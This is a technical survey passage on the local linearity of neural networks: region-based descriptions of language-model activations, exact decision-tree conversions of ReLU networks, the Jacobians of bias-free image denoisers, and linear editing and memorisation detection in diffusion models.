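*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as a collection of 1,000 to 32,000 Gaussian clouds, without using the borders between the networks' linear regions. Each cloud has a centre and ten main directions of variation, so an activation is approximately a centre plus an offset. One cloud in Llama covers film and television genres, and its directions separate fantasy from detective stories and television series.

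To test whether these parts affect behaviour, they altered the parts of an activation that seemed to encode a particular fact and checked the model's answers. When the fact was a place's continent, their method scored 85.7 percent on Gemma, against 71.7 percent for sparse autoencoders and 84.2 percent for a leading method trained with labels. On a multiple-choice task, it scored 80.2 percent, against 92.0 percent for the labelled method. Using only the regions' centres made little difference to the geographical tasks but reduced the multiple-choice score from 80 to 39 percent. The region was therefore enough to identify some information, but the rest depended on the position within it.

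Moving activations towards a centre also steered the text towards a topic. On Gemma, this steering had a median score about twice that of sparse autoencoders, but naming the topic in the prompt worked better than both. These results support using local regions as units. But Shafran and colleagues fit the clouds to where the activations lie, so they don't show that the network's linear maps, or the borders between them, are the right units.

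### A list of every piece

Another approach keeps every region unchanged. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, turns a network into a tree of yes-or-no questions. The first question is whether the first hidden unit is on, the second is whether the second unit is on, and so on. Later questions depend on earlier answers, which determine the affine function that reaches each unit. Every route through the tree ends in a leaf with one affine map. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an exactly equivalent tree exists for any feedforward ReLU network.

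Aytekin gives the example of a network trained to compute x² from inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. It has four hidden units, so the full tree has 2⁴ = 16 leaves. Many are impossible, such as one that requires x to be both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Removing them leaves five:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| x below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
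| x above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This list explains the network. The borders are not symmetrical around zero, so the network has not learned the symmetry of x². Above x = 1, its output rises in a straight line and reaches about 32 at x = 10, where x² is 100.

The example works because it has only five linear pieces and one input. A first layer with 64 units already gives the full tree 2⁶⁴ branches, which Aytekin calls intractable. Removing impossible branches helps, but an enormous number can remain. His claim that the equivalence holds for any activation function is true only in a weak sense, since a smooth function needs infinitely many branches. He also treats normalisation layers as linear, but those in transformers are not.

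Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) give a faster exact conversion in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*. They acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand, because each question involves many features at once, and that image tasks may still be too large for the method. They therefore use the tree to score each feature's importance for one decision, a part of the input space or the whole data set. These scores are readable, but unlike the tree, they don't determine what the network computes.

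A complete list of linear regions and their affine maps isn't necessarily an explanation. The network's weights also determine every output, and nobody regards a printout of them as an explanation. The list of regions is usually longer than the list of the network's parameters. A network with 784 inputs, 200 hidden units in one layer and 10 outputs has 159,010 parameters. Each region's affine map has 7,850 numbers, so the maps for just 21 regions contain more numbers than the network has parameters.

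### What a shorter description would need

The list is long because it repeats the same information. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds the same term to the map of every region where it is on. Recording each term once removes the repetition, but the result is the network's original weights. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses this sharing to represent a tree of 2^M leaves with only M units. The sharing makes the tree compact to store and train, but not necessarily easier to understand.

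A shorter explanation has to use some regularity that isn't obvious from the weights. The sawtooth network has 1,024 linear pieces, but "fold the interval in half ten times" describes all of them. Someone with a list of every slope and border could still miss the folding.

Without an exact rule of this kind, one can merge regions whose maps are nearly the same. Sudjianto and colleagues replaced thousands of regions in a credit network with a single model, and Fan and colleagues covered a range of lesions with four maps. The simplified description is valid only for the inputs and error tolerance used to make it.

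One can also merge linear regions by meaning. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) labels each region with the class the network assigns there, instead of counting regions. These labels show which inputs the network assigns to the same class, but the network may apply very different maps in two regions with the same label.

Units that switch together could provide another kind of shared structure. If 1,000 units formed 20 groups, and the units in each group always switched together, there would be at most about a million patterns instead of 2^1000. One could then try to explain the 20 groups rather than the patterns. Black and colleagues suggested looking for something similar, directions in the space of spline codes. They expected these directions to interact, so that the effect of two together would not always be the sum of their separate effects.

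## What has local linearity revealed about image denoisers?

A denoiser takes a noisy image and estimates the clean one. To train a denoising network, researchers add random noise to clean images and adjust the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the network's output and the original. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and applying such a network many times, removing a little noise at each step. The denoiser therefore contains what a diffusion model has learned about images.

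Local linear analysis has explained more about denoisers than about classifiers, partly because there is a formula for the Jacobian of an ideal denoiser.

### The ideal denoiser and its Jacobian

Let y = x + n be a noisy image, where x is the clean image and n is Gaussian noise, independent across pixels, with standard deviation σ. Many clean images could have produced the same y. The estimate of x with the smallest expected squared error is the posterior mean, E[x | y], which is the average of those images weighted by their probability given y.

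Robbins in 1956 and Miyasawa in 1961 showed how to obtain the posterior mean from p(y), the probability density of noisy images, without knowing the density of clean ones:

E[x | y] = y + σ²∇log p(y).

Many papers call this Tweedie's formula. The gradient ∇log p(y), called the score, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, so an ideal denoiser moves a noisy image towards more probable ones.

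To prove the identity, we differentiate the density p(y), which is an average, over all clean images x, of a Gaussian density centred on x. The gradient of each Gaussian at y is its value there times (x − y)/σ². Averaging these gradients gives ∇p(y) = p(y)(E[x | y] − y)/σ², and dividing by p(y) gives the result.

A network f trained on squared error therefore also estimates the score, as (f(y) − y)/σ², which a diffusion model needs to turn noise into images. In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) use this to derive a bound showing that the distribution of generated images is close to the true one if the denoiser's error is close to the smallest possible at every noise level.

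The Jacobian follows from the same reasoning. When y changes, the probability of each clean image x given y changes at a relative rate of (x − E[x | y])/σ². Applying this to the average gives

J(y) = Cov[x | y] / σ².

Here Cov[x | y] is the posterior covariance, a matrix that records how pixels vary together across the clean images compatible with y. If pixels i and j tend to be bright together in those images, raising noisy pixel j raises the estimate of pixel i. A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the same holds for the ideal Jacobian. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor.)

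Suppose an image has only two pixels, which are always equal, and their shared brightness varies far more than the noise. Every entry of the ideal Jacobian is then close to 1/2, so the denoiser replaces both pixels with roughly their average. It keeps nearly all of the component along (1, 1), which has an eigenvalue near 1, and removes the component along (1, −1), which can only be noise and has an eigenvalue of 0.

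The ideal Jacobian usually depends on the input. If a single pixel is 1 or −1 with equal probability and σ = 0.5, the ideal output is tanh(4y). At y = 0 both values are equally likely, so the posterior variance is 1 and the slope is 1/0.25 = 4. At y = 1 the clean value is almost certainly 1 and the slope is only about 0.005, so nearly all of the output is net bias. An ideal denoiser therefore need not be homogeneous. Removing the constants from a network amounts to assuming that a rescaled image is still an image.

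*On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (2023) uses the formula to find the main directions of uncertainty in any chosen part of an image, given only a trained denoiser. These directions show how the clean image might differ from the network's estimate.

### Denoising without constants

Mohan and colleagues measured the net bias of convolutional denoisers at different noise levels (σ), with pixel values from 0 to 255. In a network trained on noise levels from 0 to 100, the net bias stayed small throughout. In networks trained only up to 55 or 30, it was small within the training range but grew very rapidly above it, and the networks stopped denoising properly.

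Mohan and colleagues then removed every additive constant, including those in batch normalisation, from four kinds of convolutional network. All four worked at noise levels far outside their training range. One bias-free network, trained on noise levels from 0 to 10, denoised a photograph at noise level 90 about as well as the best methods, while its ordinary counterpart performed poorly. The two networks differed only in their constants, so this is good evidence that the constants caused the failure. The result doesn't explain why the rest of the network succeeds at noise levels it wasn't trained on, as they acknowledge.

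Homogeneity partly explains this. A photograph at noise level 90 is nine times the same photograph with one-ninth of the contrast at noise level 10. Since f(9y) = 9f(y), the network's output for the first is nine times its output for the second, which has a noise level it was trained on. The network therefore only has to denoise faint images, which resemble the many nearly flat patches in photographs.

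In *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, Saied and Fleuret (2026) made this argument quantitative for networks that also treat a uniform change in brightness consistently. They rescaled every noisy patch to the same contrast and measured difficulty as its distance from the equally rescaled clean patch. The range containing the middle 95 percent of difficulties at noise level 10 also contained 88 percent of those at level 50, but the corresponding range at level 50 contained only 19 percent of those at level 10. This fits their finding that networks generalise better from low noise to high noise than the other way round.

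Removing the constants helps with only some kinds of change. Mohan and colleagues found that bias-free networks trained on Gaussian noise also removed uniformly distributed noise. But when the researchers added blur to the images, the networks did not generalise to new amounts of blur.

### Filters that follow edges

In a bias-free denoiser, each output pixel is a weighted sum of all the noisy pixels, and the weights form one row of the Jacobian. Displaying a row as an image shows which pixels the network averages to produce that output. A Wiener filter, the classical linear denoiser, averages in the same way everywhere, so it blurs edges.

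Mohan and colleagues found that the network's filters adapt to the image. In a uniform area, a filter averages pixels in all directions, but near an edge it averages only those on one side. The filters also widen as the noise increases, since averaging more pixels cancels more noise. Their weights add up to one, though a few are negative. Engineers had designed filters with these properties by hand, but all four kinds of network learned them through training. The evidence consists of pictures of the filters for a few pixels.

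The singular value decomposition describes the whole Jacobian. For ten photographic patches of 40 by 40 pixels, at noise level 50, most of the 1,600 singular values were close to zero. The input and output directions with larger singular values nearly coincided. The network therefore approximately projects the noisy image onto a subspace, discarding the part outside it. The directions it keeps look like features of the clean image, and the ones it discards look like unstructured noise.

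Mohan and colleagues measured the size of the subspace by adding up the squared singular values. This total, d, equals the amount of noise that would pass through the matrix, divided by σ². As the noise level σ rose, d fell roughly as 1/σ, so doubling the noise roughly halved the number of dimensions the network kept. The smaller subspaces at high noise lay almost entirely inside the larger ones at low noise, and at noise levels from 10 to 100 the subspace still contained nearly all of the clean image.

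These measurements explain the size of the errors. If the clean image passes through unchanged, the mean squared error comes only from the noise that gets through and is about σ²d. With d proportional to 1/σ, this error is proportional to σ, so it doubles when the noise level doubles. If the subspace were fixed, d would be constant and the error would quadruple. The networks' measured errors fit the prediction of doubling, even though the calculation ignores the Jacobian's dependence on the noise.

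### Denoising as shrinkage

Kadkhodaie and colleagues decomposed the Jacobians of bias-free denoisers into eigenvectors. For simplicity they assumed that the Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, as it would in an ideal denoiser. With eigenvectors e_k of length 1 and eigenvalues λ_k, the output is then

f(y) = λ_1(e_1 · y)e_1 + λ_2(e_2 · y)e_2 + …

The network in effect measures how much of each pattern e_k the noisy image contains, multiplies that amount by λ_k, and adds the scaled patterns together. Older denoising methods do the same with wavelets and other patterns designed in advance. In the network, both the patterns and the factors λ_k depend on the image.

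The best factor for a fixed pattern would be easy to find if one knew the clean image. If the clean image contains an amount c of the pattern, the factor with the smallest expected error is

λ = c² / (c² + σ²).

The shrinkage factor λ is 0.9 when c is three times the noise level, 0.5 when they are equal, and 0.1 when c is a third of the noise level. The error per pattern is λσ², of which λ²σ² is noise that gets through and the rest is signal that the shrinkage removes. The estimate σ²d includes only the noise, so it is accurate when nearly all the factors are close to 0 or 1.

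A result in statistics known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate explains why training pushes most eigenvalues towards zero. The expected squared error equals the average of

‖y − f(y)‖² + 2σ² tr J(y) − σ²N,

where N is the number of pixels and the trace, tr J(y), is the sum of the eigenvalues. Completely suppressing a fixed pattern that the network had left alone lowers the second term by 2σ². It raises the first by c² + σ² on average, because the output now differs from the input by everything the input contained of that pattern. Suppression therefore reduces the error whenever the clean image contains less of the pattern than the noise does.

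### Two networks learn the same function

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also used these denoisers to generate images. They trained the two networks in each pair on separate sets of 80-by-80-pixel face photographs, then had both generate images from the same starting noise. Networks trained on 100 images or fewer produced near copies of their own training images, and those trained on 1,000 produced distorted versions of them. When each network was trained on 100,000 images, the two generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble images in either training set.

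With enough data, the learned function hardly depends on which images the network saw. Networks trained on different images don't always agree, though. In one example, two networks diverged about halfway through and produced different faces. Agreement also doesn't prove that they learned the true distribution of faces, because two networks with the same architecture and training method may make the same mistakes.

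A set of 100,000 images is tiny for a space with 6,400 dimensions, so the architecture and training method must strongly favour certain functions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for this preference in the eigenvectors. For a noisy image of a face, the eigenvectors were wave-like patterns along the contours and across the smooth areas, with finer waves for smaller eigenvalues. The researchers call such a set a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

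### Three tests with known answers

Such patterns may be the best way to describe photographs, in which case any good denoiser would use them. To separate the network's biases from the properties of the data, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on images for which they knew something about the ideal denoiser.

They compared how quickly the error falls as the noise level σ decreases. Denoising researchers usually report error as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 decibels when the mean squared error falls by a factor of ten. If a 10-decibel improvement in the input improves the output by 8 decibels, the slope of output PSNR against input PSNR is 0.8. A slope of 1 means the mean squared error is proportional to σ², and a slope of 1/2 means it is proportional to σ.

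| Training images | Ideal slope | Network's slope |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth regions with smooth contours | α/(α + 1), such as 0.67 for α = 2 and 0.8 for α = 4 | Close to ideal |
| Disks described by five numbers | 1 | Below 1 |
| Faces with shuffled pixels | Same as for ordinary faces | Much lower than for ordinary faces |

In the images with contours, the number α measures how smooth the regions and contours are. Mathematicians had already shown that bandlets, which are waves that follow contours, are nearly optimal for denoising such images. The k-th largest squared coefficient in the best bandlet basis falls as 1/k^(α+1), so the number of coefficients above the noise grows as σ^(−2/(α+1)) when the noise decreases. Multiplying this number by σ² gives an error proportional to σ^(2α/(α+1)), and hence a slope of α/(α + 1). (The dimension that Mohan and colleagues measured in photographs, proportional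 to 1/σ, corresponds to α = 1.)

The networks' slopes closely matched these values, and their eigenvectors resembled bandlets with more flexible shapes. We would expect this if networks are biased toward such patterns. But a slope only describes how fast the error falls, so a network could have the ideal slope and still make errors several times larger than necessary at every noise level.

The disks varied in horizontal and vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness. At low noise, an ideal denoiser keeps only the five directions that correspond to small changes in these quantities, which gives an error of 5σ² and a slope of 1. The network's first five eigenvectors closely matched these directions, but the network also kept waves along the disk's edge and across the background, and it kept more of them as the noise decreased. These waves let noise through without helping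 to describe a disk, so they must come from the network and its training rather than from the data, which makes the disks the most convincing of the three tests.

For the third test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every face in the same random order. An ideal denoiser would do just as well on these images, since it could put the pixels back in place, remove the noise and shuffle them again. The network's errors were much larger than on ordinary faces, which confirms that it depends on neighbouring pixels being related, as one would expect of any convolutional network. Once unshuffled, the eigenvectors were noisier than before but still followed the features of the face, so the network had learned part of the arrangement.

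### Why the method suits denoisers

Denoisers are the strongest case for local linear analysis. For a bias-free ReLU denoiser, the local linear description is exact, with no constant term. The input and output are images of the same size, so each singular vector is also an image, and we can check whether the network keeps or removes it. The covariance formula also gives a standard to compare the network against. Classifiers have no such standard, because nobody knows how much weight an ideal classifier should give to a pixel.

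The Jacobians at different images all shrink the image along waves that follow its contours, and they keep fewer waves when there is more noise. This shared pattern explains more than a separate matrix for every noisy image would, because it describes the network's behaviour over many inputs, even though it comes from examining one input at a time.

The Jacobian shows which basis the network uses for an image, but not how the network finds the contours and selects that basis. Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest that convolutions produce the waves in this basis, because the eigenvectors of a convolution are sinusoids, and that ReLUs adapt the waves to the contours. They don't prove this or formally define the class of bases they have in mind.

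Mohan and colleagues describe their interpretations as very local, because small changes to the image change the Jacobian. The Jacobian may change only slightly, as it did in Fan and colleagues' CT denoiser, but the size of the change probably differs between networks.

The evidence comes from small networks and small images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues used two architectures, with 0.7 million and 7.6 million parameters. The Jacobian for an 80 by 80 pixel image has about 41 million entries, and this number grows with the square of the number of pixels, so published decompositions cover only a handful of images.

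### Is the Jacobian nearly symmetric?

Describing denoising as shrinkage requires a nearly symmetric Jacobian. As evidence of this symmetry, Mohan and colleagues found that the input and output directions match wherever the singular values are not negligible. Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, tested the symmetry of the whole matrix in a colour denoiser with 0.82 million parameters.

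This network was trained on noise levels up to about 64 and, as expected, generalised to higher ones. At level 200 it raised the PSNR from 7.4 to 20.0 decibels. But its Jacobian J was not symmetric. The size of J − Jᵀ, the difference between J and its transpose, was 0.93 times the size of J. This ratio would be 0 for a symmetric matrix and, if size means the square root of the sum of squared entries, about 1.4 for a large random matrix.

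With an asymmetric Jacobian, the network's estimated score can't be the gradient of any log density. Markou still used the network to generate images and fill in missing parts, since the sampling method needs only the estimate. The asymmetry is a more serious problem for interpretation, because the shrinkage formula assumes an orthogonal basis of eigenvectors, which an asymmetric matrix may not have. The singular value decomposition still works, but the pattern the network detects in its input may then differ from the one it outputs.

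The result comes from a single trained network, so it doesn't show how common such asymmetry is. Markou also clipped the noisy images to the valid pixel range during training, so the noise was not exactly Gaussian and the covariance formula doesn't strictly apply.

Some asymmetry in the Jacobian is expected anyway, because these bias-free networks are blind, meaning they don't receive the noise level as an input. *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (2026) finds that blind denoisers perform as well as denoisers that are given the noise level, which implies that they can infer it accurately from the image. But the inferred level changes slightly when the image changes. If a network applied the ideal denoiser for the level it inferred, this dependence would add a term to the Jacobian with a single input direction and a single output direction, which need not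 match.

### Extending the analysis to transformers

A denoiser that contains attention and normalisation layers is not homogeneous and has no linear regions. Saied and Fleuret restore homogeneity without changing these layers. They subtract the mean pixel value from the noisy image, divide by the standard deviation of its pixels, apply the network, and then reverse both steps on the output. For any positive number a and any number b, the result satisfies

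f(ay + b1) = af(y) + b1,

where 1 is an image whose pixels all equal 1. They also prove that every function with this property has this form, so the wrapper imposes no further restriction.

Homogeneity alone implies that the output equals the Jacobian times the input. Differentiating f(αy) = αf(y) with respect to α and setting α to 1 gives f(y) = J(y)y wherever the network is differentiable. The second property means that each row of the Jacobian sums to one, so the rows are averaging filters, even in a transformer.

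This linearity is weaker than that of a ReLU network, because the Jacobian generally changes whenever the image changes in anything other than contrast and overall brightness. But it is stronger than the pointwise linearity of Golden's matrices for language models, because J(y) also gives the correct response to very small changes in the image.

Saied and Fleuret applied the wrapper to SwinIR, a transformer for image restoration. After training only at noise level 10, the wrapped model remained stable at level 90, while the original degraded severely. In the examples they show, the wrapped model's filters also followed edges. The wrapper reduced accuracy only slightly at the training noise level, by at most 0.15 decibels in their tests of a convolutional network.

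The analysis of filters can be applied to transformers, but the findings about harmonic bases do not carry over. An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, compared a standard convolutional diffusion model with a transformer that required the same amount of computation. The convolutional model trained on 100,000 images had the wave-like eigenvectors, while the transformer's were sparse and irregular regardless of the number of training images. In discussing this work, *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) likewise reports that no obvious regularities emerged that could be systematically exploited.

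Yet the transformer generalised at least as well as the convolutional model. With 1,000 or 10,000 training images, the transformer had a smaller gap between its performance on training images and on new ones, and with 100,000 both models' gaps were small. Geometry-adaptive harmonic bases are therefore not necessary for a diffusion model to generalise. An and colleagues link the transformer's generalisation to attention that focuses on nearby positions. When they restricted attention in the early layers to nearby positions, the gap shrank further.

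This difference is surprising because the ideal Jacobian is the same for every architecture. However, two good denoisers can have dissimilar Jacobians, because functions with similar values can have very different slopes. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000y) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. A network can therefore have a low denoising error even if its Jacobian is far from the posterior covariance.

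Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, found differences of this kind in three transformers trained on ImageNet. They estimated the ten largest eigenvalues at 19 noise levels, using 100 images at each. The three models had very similar denoising errors, but the models that generated better images had larger eigenvalues, especially in the early and middle steps of generation. Because their eigenvalues differed, at most one of the models can have had the ideal Jacobian. The estimates used input changes of length 1 instead of infinitesimal ones, so they describe an average response over that distance.

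Graikos and colleagues tested whether the Jacobian's eigenvalues affect image quality by adding a term to the training objective that strengthens the network's response in the direction of its own error. They expected this to raise the leading eigenvalues, and it did in a two-dimensional example. On ImageNet, the generated images improved on standard measures, and improved further when the researchers also suppressed the network's response to random perturbations. The Jacobian therefore seems to affect generation in ways that the denoising error doesn't measure, although the extra terms may also have changed other properties of the network.

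## Are large diffusion models locally linear, and over what range?

Most large diffusion models have no exact linear regions. The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, for example, contains GELU activations, attention and normalisation, so its Jacobian gives only a linear approximation of the model near a given input.

We can measure how far a local linear approximation holds. Let f(x) be the network's estimate of the clean image, J its Jacobian at x, and d a unit vector. We compare f(x + td) with f(x) + tJd as the step length t grows. In a ReLU network the two are equal until the path crosses a border between linear regions. In a smooth network the gap grows roughly as t² at first, and the range is the largest t up to which the gap stays within a chosen tolerance.

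### A pixel with two possible values

In the earlier example of a single pixel whose clean value is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the ideal estimate is tanh(y/σ²), where y is the noisy value and σ is the noise level. Its slope at y = 0 is 1/σ², so the linear prediction around that point is y/σ².

With σ = 2, the linear prediction at y = 1 is 0.25 and the true value is 0.245. With σ = 0.3, the prediction at y = 0.1 is 1.11 and the true value is 0.80. That prediction is also impossible, because an average of 1 and −1 can't exceed 1. The linear range grows with the noise level. At any σ, the linear prediction is about 5 percent too high at y = 0.4σ², which is 1.6 for σ = 2 but only 0.036 for σ = 0.3.

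The range also depends on the starting point. With σ = 0.3 and y = 1, the clean value is almost certainly 1, and the estimate stays above 0.97 until y drops to about 0.2. A single, nearly constant map approximates the estimate over that range. The linear approximation breaks down quickly only near y = 0, where a small change in the noisy value changes which of the two clean values is more likely.

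### The range test on real models

*Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, applies this test to four diffusion models. One is a convolutional model trained on CIFAR-10, two are transformers, one trained on CelebA faces and the other on ImageNet, and the fourth is the first stage of DeepFloyd IF, which generates images from text. The images were 32 or 64 pixels wide, and each model's results are averages over 15 samples.

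Diffusion models label noise levels by a time that runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. At times near 0.7, the linear predictions stayed close to the true outputs in all four models, even for steps of length 40 (for comparison, pure noise in a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55). Near time 0, steps of that length gave much larger errors.

Chen and colleagues also measured the rank of the Jacobian, which they defined as the number of singular values needed to reach 98 percent of the sum of their squares. Between times 0.2 and 0.7, this was less than a tenth of the number of dimensions in every model. Close to time 0 or time 1, it was nearly the full number. High rank is unsurprising at low noise, where a denoiser should leave most of the image alone. Near pure noise it may be an artefact. These networks predict the noise, and the estimate of the clean image is

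f(x) = (x − √(1 − α) ε(x)) / √α,

where ε(x) is the predicted noise and α is the clean image's share of the mixture. As α approaches 0, dividing by √α magnifies any error in ε(x).

The evidence for linearity is weaker than a step of 40 suggests because Chen and colleagues, like Fan and colleagues with the CT denoiser, compared whole outputs rather than the changes in them. They used the ratio of the outputs' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, both of which are 1 for a perfect match. If a step changes an output of length 50 by a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, a prediction of no change at all would still score 0.995 on both measures.

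The direction of the step also matters. If only a tenth of the dimensions affect the output, a random step of length 40 has a component of length only about 13 in those dimensions. Steps along the leading singular vectors, which change the output most, are therefore a more demanding test of linearity.

The input at time 0.7 is also noisier than a reader might expect. Under the usual schedule for the convolutional model, α is about 0.007 at that time, so the input is almost entirely noise.

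### Why more noise makes the denoiser more linear

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of images. Each image belongs to one of K equally likely classes, and the images in a class have a Gaussian distribution on a flat subspace with few dimensions. The subspaces are perpendicular to one another. The ideal denoiser is then

f(x) = √α (w_1(x)P_1x + … + w_K(x)P_Kx),

where P_k projects onto the subspace of class k. The weights w_k(x) add up to 1, and each is proportional to

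exp(α‖P_k x‖² / (2(1 − α))).

With a single class, its weight is always 1 and the denoiser is exactly linear. With several classes, all the nonlinearity comes from the weights. When α is small, the exponents are small, so the weights are nearly equal and hardly change with x. The two-valued pixel works similarly, since its estimate is a weighted average of 1 and −1.

Chen and colleagues prove that the error of the linear approximation is at most of order t²α/(1 − α). The factor α/(1 − α) is 9 when α = 0.9 and about 0.11 when α = 0.1. The bound explains the trend with noise, but it doesn't predict how large a step can be before the approximation fails for a particular network.

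Chen and colleagues also prove that the rank of the ideal Jacobian can't exceed the total dimension of the subspaces. That limit applies at every noise level, so it doesn't explain the high rank measured near times 0 and 1. They acknowledge this gap and note that a trained network only approximates the ideal denoiser.

### From a singular vector to an edit

If v is an input direction from the singular value decomposition of J, with gain s and output direction u, the linear approximation gives

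f(x + tv) ≈ f(x) + tsu.

Adding v to the noisy image should therefore add the pattern u to the estimated clean image. Doubling t should double the change, and a negative t should reverse it. The editing method that Chen and colleagues built on this, LOCO Edit, works as follows:

1. Run the model's sampling procedure backwards to turn a photograph into a noisy image, usually at a time between 0.5 and 0.7.
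2. Mark a region, such as the eyes. Find the five input directions that most affect the estimate there, and choose one.
3. Find the five input directions that most affect the rest of the image, and remove their components from the chosen direction.
4. Rescale the result to length 1, add a multiple of it to the noisy image, and run the sampling procedure forwards.

The third step reduces unwanted changes but doesn't rule them out, because the rest of the image also depends on directions beyond the five it removes. Chen and colleagues changed the size of eyes, the curl of hair and the architecture of churches without further training. Their steps of up to 15 in either direction were small compared with the length of pure noise in these larger images, which is about 443 at 256 pixels wide. The researchers report that linearity held well even for steps of 300.

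Some changes, such as adding glasses to a face, aren't easy to find among the leading directions. For the glasses edit, Chen and colleagues ran a text-to-image model with and without the words "with glasses" and took the difference δ between the two estimates. Moving the noisy image along the vector Jᵀδ increases the estimate's component along δ fastest. They used this vector as the editing direction, after the same removal step.

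### How the edits compared with others

In 2023, Park and colleagues introduced Pullback, a method that finds meaningful directions using the Jacobian of the map from the noisy input to the bottleneck. The bottleneck is the narrow middle layer of a U-Net, the usual convolutional architecture for diffusion models. Chen and colleagues found that in their CIFAR-10 model this Jacobian also had low rank and the map from input to bottleneck was close to linear. They preferred to use the estimated image rather than the bottleneck because one can mark a region in the image, and because not every architecture has a bottleneck.

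The LOCO Edit paper compared its method with Pullback and three other published methods on faces. Asyrp also edits the bottleneck, NoiseCLR learns directions from 100 images, and BlendedDiffusion changes a marked region to match a text. The comparison also included a method that uses the Jacobian of the predicted noise. People judged whether each edit changed exactly one major feature, and whether the same direction changed the same feature in other photographs.

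| Method | Successful local edits | Successful transfers | Time to find a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO Edit | 80% | 91% | 79 seconds |
| BlendedDiffusion | 55% | not possible | 120 seconds |
| Asyrp | 47% | 58% | 475 seconds |
| Jacobian of predicted noise | 37% | 24% | 44 seconds |
| Pullback | 32% | 14% | 8 seconds |
| NoiseCLR | 32% | 66% | 1 day |

The test covered only 15 directions per method. Its definition of success favours methods that work on a marked region, which only LOCO Edit and BlendedDiffusion do here. BlendedDiffusion kept the image closer to the original, but sometimes only because it made no visible edit.

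The poor result for the predicted noise follows from the formula for f. The two Jacobians come from the same network, but a change to x that doesn't affect the estimated image changes the predicted noise ε(x) instead. So when the Jacobian of f has low rank, the Jacobian of ε has high rank, and most of its directions are not useful. A network's linear map can therefore look simple or complex depending on which of two equivalent outputs one examines.

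Local linearity does not imply that a direction found for one face will work on another, so the transfers' 91 percent success rate suggests that the Jacobians of different faces have something in common. Most of the faces were centred, which makes transfer easier. The directions still worked after moderate changes in position and on some other data sets, but they had almost no effect on images that lacked the feature.

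### Editing directions are directions of uncertainty

The Jacobian of an ideal denoiser is the posterior covariance divided by σ², so its leading singular vectors are the directions in which the clean image is most uncertain. When noise hides whether a mouth is open, for example, a small change to the noisy image can move the estimate toward an open or a closed mouth. The same directions therefore describe both the uncertainty about an image and the easiest ways to edit it.

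Manor and Michaeli compute them for this first purpose in *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising*. They start with random directions v and replace each with (f(y + cv) − f(y))/c for a small c, which approximates Jv. They then make the results perpendicular to each other, rescale them to length 1 and repeat. Each repetition brings the vectors closer to the directions with the largest eigenvalues. The method only runs the denoiser forwards and never stores the Jacobian. On faces with a noise level of 122 out of 255, the directions corresponded to changes in features such as the colour of a moustache, the thickness of the lips and how far the mouth was open.

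Manor and Michaeli also show what the linear approximation leaves out. For a single pixel, let μ2, μ3 and μ4 be the averages of the second, third and fourth powers of the clean value's distance from its mean, given the noisy value. They prove that

μ2 = σ²f′, μ3 = σ²μ2′ and μ4 = σ²μ3′ + 3μ2²,

where the primes are derivatives with respect to y. For the two-valued pixel at y = 0, f′ = 1/σ², so μ2 = 1. Carrying the derivatives through gives μ3 = 0 and μ4 = −2 + 3 = 1. A Gaussian with the same variance would have μ4 = 3. The curvature of the denoiser therefore distinguishes two sharp possibilities from a single broad spread, which the slope alone can't do.

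If all of an ideal denoiser's derivatives above the first vanish at some noisy image, the posterior over clean images there must be Gaussian. So if the denoiser is exactly linear around that image, the posterior can't be split between distinct alternatives.

### What the slope alone can reveal

An edit relies on the linear approximation over the whole distance it moves the image. Other methods use only the Jacobian at a point, so they don't need a long linear range.

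*JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jacobian to find parts of a generated image that a model has copied from its training data. If the model has memorised a region, its estimate there should hardly change with the noisy input. Kim and Lee (2026) had looked for this in the diagonal of the Jacobian, which records how strongly each pixel affects its own estimate. But diagonal entries are also small where a denoiser averages over many pixels. In a plain wall of 100 pixels, each entry may be only 0.01.

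Mahajan and colleagues therefore add up each row of the Jacobian, after rescaling the estimate to match the contrast of the noisy image. The row sum is how much one output pixel changes per unit of brightness added to every input pixel in the same channel. It is 100 × 0.01 = 1 for the wall and 0 for a fully memorised region.

They tested this on a transformer trained on faces, with a watermark pasted into a tenth of the training images. The median row sum was 0.97 in ordinary images and 0.48 inside the watermarks. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it was 0.88 in ordinary images and 0.41 in regions the model had copied. On images containing copied regions, their map's overlap with the true copied area scored 0.969, where 1 is perfect. The diagonal alone scored 0.594, and Kim and Lee's best method, which subtracts a reference map, scored 0.913.

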